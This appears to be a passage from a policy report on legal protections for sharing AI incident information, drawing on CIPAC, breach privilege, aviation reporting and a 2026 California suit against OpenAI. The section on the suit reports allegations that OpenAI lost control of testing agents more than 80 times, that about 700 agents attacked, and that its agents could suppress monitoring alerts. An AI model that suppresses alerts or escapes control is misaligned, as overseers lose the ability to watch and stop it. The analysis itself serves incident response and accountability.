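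According to CISA (2024), the exemption applied only to meetings that sought agreed advice for the government, and companies did not need it for simple briefings. Outside experts could attend by invitation but could not help write the agreed advice. People could still request CIPAC's records under the Freedom of Information Act, although exceptions for trade secrets and some other material might apply. State officials who received information also had to follow their own states' disclosure laws, some of which did not explicitly protect it.

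The government abolished CIPAC effective March 7, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. In a letter published by GPA Midstream (2025), energy trade groups asked for another way to keep the exemption.

More than a year later, on July 1, 2026, the department announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), whose councils will advise the department through CISA, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the open-meetings law too, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*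 reported.

CIPAC probably never protected executives from antitrust or regulatory liability when they discussed incidents, although HIPAA Journal reports that its successor, ANCHOR-CI, has dropped such a protection. CISA's account of CIPAC mentions no such protection, and the section of law behind the charter's exemption deals with advisory committees, not lawsuits or antitrust. Executives may have felt safer because meetings were closed, but that would not have stopped anyone from suing them.

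ANCHOR-CI could still help with preparation. It allows councils that cut across industries, and in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggests AI threats as a possible subject for one. Such a council could privately recommend common terms for lending experts. But CISA's director can approve or remove any member, so a company might hesitate to criticise the agency there. An advisory council also would not speed up a call between two developers on a Saturday morning, and that call needs no exemption from the open-meetings law.

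### How lawyers limit breach investigations

US law lets a company withhold some documents from its opponents in a lawsuit. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a court can still order a company to produce its logs. After a breach, the company's lawyer often hires the forensic firm so that its analysis counts as part of the legal work.

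Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied the effects of privilege in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), using more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and sometimes not to write a report at all. Lawyers also restrict direct conversations between investigators and the client's staff, and limit who inside the company may read the conclusions. Insurers often receive few details, which makes it harder for them to learn which firms on their panels do good work.

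Some lawyers prefer a forensic firm that does not know the client's network. One reason is a 2020 ruling that Capital One had to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant on the bank's 2019 breach. The bank already had Mandiant on retainer, and the judge concluded that it would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant had also received copies. A company can weaken its legal position by retaining a firm in advance and sharing the findings with its engineers, although both would help it respond to the next incident.

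The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, since people in several professions described them, but they can't show how many later breaches the practices caused. That would require comparing companies whose investigators wrote full reports with similar companies whose investigators did not. Even so, engineers probably can't fix a weakness that nobody is allowed to describe to them.

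The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA asks AI developers for root-cause analyses and after-action reports, as Hoefer notes, which are the documents a cautious lawyer would least like to see. Some companies get around this by running two investigations. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for its lawyers and another for its ordinary business, and a court protected most of the lawyers' material from disclosure. This approach is harder for AI incidents because it needs two teams, and very few people have investigated a misbehaving frontier model.

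Schwarcz and his colleagues would prefer confidentiality that does not depend on a lawyer's involvement. An experienced responder could then talk directly to the engineers and put advice in writing. This would matter even more if the responder worked for a competitor, because a competitor's engineer is hard to include in a lawyer's team, and sharing privileged advice with that engineer could destroy the privilege.

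### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove the pilot's name and send back the part of the form that carried it, which the pilot can keep as proof of having reported.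 If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can act on it.

The pilot also receives limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA can also use evidence from other sources, such as radar records.

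The system has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. NASA warns that these numbers cannot show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to report. Individual alerts have led to corrections of charts, procedures and equipment, but nobody has isolated the system's effect on the accident rate. US airline accidents fell greatly over the same decades, when airlines also introduced collision-warning systems and better crew training.

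The evidence that legal protection produces more reports is stronger. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect people who reported aviation incidents. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records 980 reports from Danish air traffic controllers in the year after the change, up from 15 the year before. The earlier count must have missed many incidents, because the actual number would not have risen 65-fold in a year.

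An AI version would need two changes. First, it would have to accept reports from individual employees as well as companies. A pilot fears losing a licence, but an AI developer is a company with lawyers and investors, and it may still prefer silence when the engineer who noticed the problem wants to report it. Second, it would have to keep a way to reach the people who report. NASA's anonymity works for spreading lessons, but it means nobody can phone the pilot for help later. A host for AI reports could store contact details separately and ask the reporter's permission before connecting them with another company.

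### Access terms for an AI responder

A developer can reduce most of the risks without waiting for a new law, and should start by clearing named outside responders in advance. Each would prove their identity, declare financial interests, sign a confidentiality agreement and receive an account that stays locked until an incident. The company could test these accounts every three months so that an expired password doesn't delay the response.

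The helper's access can then grow with the task:

| Task | What the helper may use | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| First advice | A spoken account of the agent's behaviour | No files change hands |
| Containment | Selected logs and a list of running jobs | The developer's staff carry out every step |
| Finding the cause | Full transcripts, on the developer's machines | Masked personal data and a record of every search |
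| Experiments | A sealed copy of the model, on site | The helper can question the model but not copy its weights |

The developer should have to answer a request for the next level of access within a fixed time, perhaps one hour during containment and two days afterwards. Without a deadline, a nervous lawyer could refuse by not replying. Helpers should also be able to choose some transcripts at random, so that the developer does not select all the evidence.

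On-site work protects secrets better than sending files, but it is slow if the expert has to travel. A video call is enough for the first two levels. For the other two, the company could set aside a room with machines that have no internet connection and have staff check any notes before they leave the room. METR worked at OpenAI's offices on broadly similar principles, so developers have already accepted some of these terms.

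Limits on reusing what a responder learns need more care. An agreement with a responder could borrow the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses. A competitor's engineer might also agree not to work on closely related products for six months. Few engineers would accept a longer ban, and the most experienced could be the first to refuse.

The developer and the outside responders should agree on what may be redacted before either knows what the report will contain. The agreement could allow the developer to remove weights, passwords, personal data and specified trade secrets, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Each redaction would be labeled with its category, and a neutral person would settle disputes within a week. Urgent warnings to other companies should go out within a day, with only the dangerous details removed.

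Competition lawyers could approve a standard agenda that keeps prices, customers and release dates off the call. The legal question is harder if several developers discover the same dangerous behaviour and want to pause together, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products could look like an illegal restriction of supply, even if safety is the true reason. Each company could decide alone after hearing the warning. If they wanted a joint plan, they could ask the US Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. The department normally takes weeks or months to answer, so the companies would have to ask before an incident.

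### California's suit against OpenAI

Legal protection could also help a careless company escape responsibility. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

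The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count many more violations if it treated every misleading statement to every customer separately, but the orders could still matter more than the fines.

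*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The case gives opponents of immunity a strong argument. By the state's account, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If those two figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of them. Bonta's office complains that even with subpoenas it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that shares this little under legal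 pressure might share even less without it.

A company lawyer could instead see the suit as a reason not to invite investigators or publish findings about the risks of the company's models. The complaint puts the number of attacking agents at about 700, the same figure that METR and Redwood had reported after OpenAI invited them to investigate. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Whether the suit discourages such openness will become clearer when another company has a serious incident.

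Aviation has also had trouble with leniency. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. Airlines could avoid a fine by reporting a violation and promptly correcting it, and an FAA supervisor accepted the report. But Southwest had kept the planes in service for more than 1,400 further flights. After FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The leniency policy was reasonable, but nobody had checked that Southwest had promptly corrected the violation.

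### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A safe harbor can offer several strengths of protection. With the weakest, nobody may use the report itself as evidence against the company. A stronger version also excludes evidence that investigators found only because of the report. The strongest forgives the event altogether, whatever other evidence exists. Existing systems mostly protect particular information or reduce a penalty, and leave other routes to accountability open:

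| System | What it protects | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Threat information and the decision to share it | Lawsuits over the security failure |
| 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents | Required reports and documents made only to prepare them | The company's original records |
| NTSB investigations | The board's conclusions, which plaintiffs cannot use in damages suits | Factual evidence and the lawsuit itself |
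| US patient safety law | Analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations | Medical records and malpractice claims |
| Aviation reporting system | The reporter's identity, and freedom from some penalties | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |

The weakest version of this protection would suit AI incidents best. If it had applied in July, California could not have quoted a protected report, but it could still have used OpenAI's logs, Hugging Face's records, employees' testimony and the company's public promises. Hugging Face could still have sought compensation. Excluding everything investigators found through the report would cause far more trouble, because the state might have to prove where it had first learned each fact. A company could also rush to report everything it knew to make later evidence unusable.

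A company should get this protection only if, after an incident, it reports promptly, warns those affected, preserves the original records and stops the dangerous activity. The safe harbors that GovAI proposes would depend on its proposed rules for preserving data. If a company could protect its report and then delete the logs, the protection would in practice cover its conduct too.

The same rule could cover an outside responder's written advice, so that engineers could read it without creating new evidence for a plaintiff. The responder would also need protection from claims over honest mistakes, but not over gross negligence. Referral depends on the company calling for help, so a regulator could offer it a lower fine for doing so early. Victims' claims would be unaffected, so a careless developer would still have to pay for the damage.

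Developers and responders can put much of this in a contract, but a contract cannot bind a state attorney general or a victim who never signed it. A federal agency also cannot promise on its own that California will not use a report. Only Congress could set one rule for the whole country, and it would have to make the rule permanent so that an engineer deciding whether to phone a rival does not first have to check whether the law has expired.
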